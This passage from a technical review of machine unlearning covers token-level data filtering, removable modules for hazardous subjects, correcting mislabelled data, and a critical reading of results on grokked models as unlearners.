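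The case for a deletable expert is weaker when copies of its data appear elsewhere in the training set. A newspaper can hand over its archive, but, as Liu points out, it cannot list every quotation and paraphrase of its articles on the web. The shared parameters learn from those copies, and deleting the expert does not remove their influence. Gradient routing might absorb some of that influence into the removable part, though nobody has shown this for a licensed archive. Liu also raises the alternative of paying data owners enough that they do not want to withdraw.

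### A hazardous subject in an open-weight model

A developer who trains the model from scratch should keep the subject out of the released weights, either by filtering the data or by confining the subject to a removable module. Filtering is simpler when one version of the model is enough and the labels are good. A module makes more sense if the developer also wants a version for vetted users, or if the labels miss much of the subject.

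The best recent evidence for filtering comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. A classifier labelled individual tokens, so they could drop a medical passage and still use the rest of the document. In the stricter version, they also replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker so the model never saw them.

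The largest model trained on filtered data had no better loss on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on multiple-choice questions about biology or other subjects. They were also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

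Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can work with imperfect labels. Even a poor classifier worked well if they set it to discard more text and used enough training computation to make up for the useful text lost. They also found evidence against the objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to know when to refuse. After refusal training, their token-filtered models generalised better than the unfiltered one.

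The stronger objection to filtering is that most people who adapt open models don't train them from scratch, so they have to edit. For them, REX with its final RMU step is a better starting point than RMU alone, though it lowers general knowledge by a few points. The evidence for filtering is also indirect, because Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities and used medicine as a stand-in.

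### Mislabelled data in a small classifier

If retraining takes minutes, the best option is to correct or remove the bad labels and retrain. For a somewhat larger network, further training on the corrected data, a data-driven method, is the better first choice. It needs no stored gradients or second derivatives, and it did well on most kinds of labelling error in the tests with ResNet18. Because no one has requested deletion, the operator can judge the result by accuracy on clean test images. For a linear classifier, a Newton removal step is a better fit because it is fast and can carry a certificate.

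All of this assumes that the operator has found the errors. If many remain in the supposedly clean data, the model will learn them again through either retraining or further training. Selective synaptic dampening, a model-driven method, has succeeded against a partly identified backdoor, but that success may not carry over to ordinary labelling mistakes, because they share no trigger for an edit to target.

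### Training a model so that later edits work better

Some developers may want to prepare for deletions without deciding in advance what to isolate. Liang and Li (December 2025) studied one way to do this in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*. In grokking, a network fits its training data, makes no progress on new data for a long time, and then suddenly gets much better on new data. Liang and Li applied the same unlearning methods to copies of a network saved before and after that change.

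The table shows their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with accuracy before and after unlearning in each cell. The forget set was 15 percent of the images in two classes.

| Method and starting point | Forget set | Retain set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, early copy | 86.3% → 85.4% | 79.3% → 78.5% | 73.7% → 73.1% |
| SCRUB, grokked copy | 100% → 79.5% | 100% → 89.7% | 80.7% → 81.9% |
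| Gradient ascent, early copy | 86.3% → 75.6% | 79.3% → 75.2% | 73.7% → 69.7% |
| Gradient ascent, grokked copy | 100% → 70.9% | 100% → 81.0% | 80.7% → 80.4% |

SCRUB changed almost nothing on the early copy. On the grokked copy, it lowered accuracy on the forget set by about 20 points, and accuracy on test images rose slightly. The score of a membership attack on the forget set also fell from 0.682 to 0.614, closer to chance.

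Liang and Li attribute this to grokking, which they say separates what the network has learned from different examples. They measured the similarity between the gradients for forget and retain images, where 1 means the gradients point the same way. It was 0.999 in the early copy and 0.426 in the grokked one. When the similarity is close to 1, a step that raises the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retain set.

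They conclude that edits do less damage after grokking, but the table supports this only for test images. On the retain set, the grokked copy's accuracy fell 10 points with SCRUB and 19 with gradient ascent, far more than the early copy's. After gradient ascent, its accuracy was about the same on retained images as on new ones, so the edit apparently erased much of what the network had memorised about the data it was supposed to keep.

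Liang and Li also count lower accuracy on the forget set as better, although a model retrained without these images would still classify most of them correctly, having learned from other images in the same two classes. In their test on house numbers, the retrained model scored 84.0 percent on the forget set and 84.6 percent on test images. Judged by closeness to a retrained model, SCRUB's 79.5 percent on the grokked CIFAR-10 network is probably a better result than gradient ascent's 70.9 percent.

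The language-model evidence is weaker. Phi-1.5, a small model, did not grok the TOFU dataset as a whole, so Liang and Li compared examples it learned early with examples it learned late. Gradient ascent removed the early ones more easily, which may only mean that examples that are easy to learn are also easier to forget.

Reaching the grokked state took five to six times as much training, and Liang and Li do not recommend it as a practical measure. Under the assumptions above, even at the lower figure, the extra training would use as much compute as 4,000 edits or four retrainings from scratch. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave part of the benefit without full grokking.
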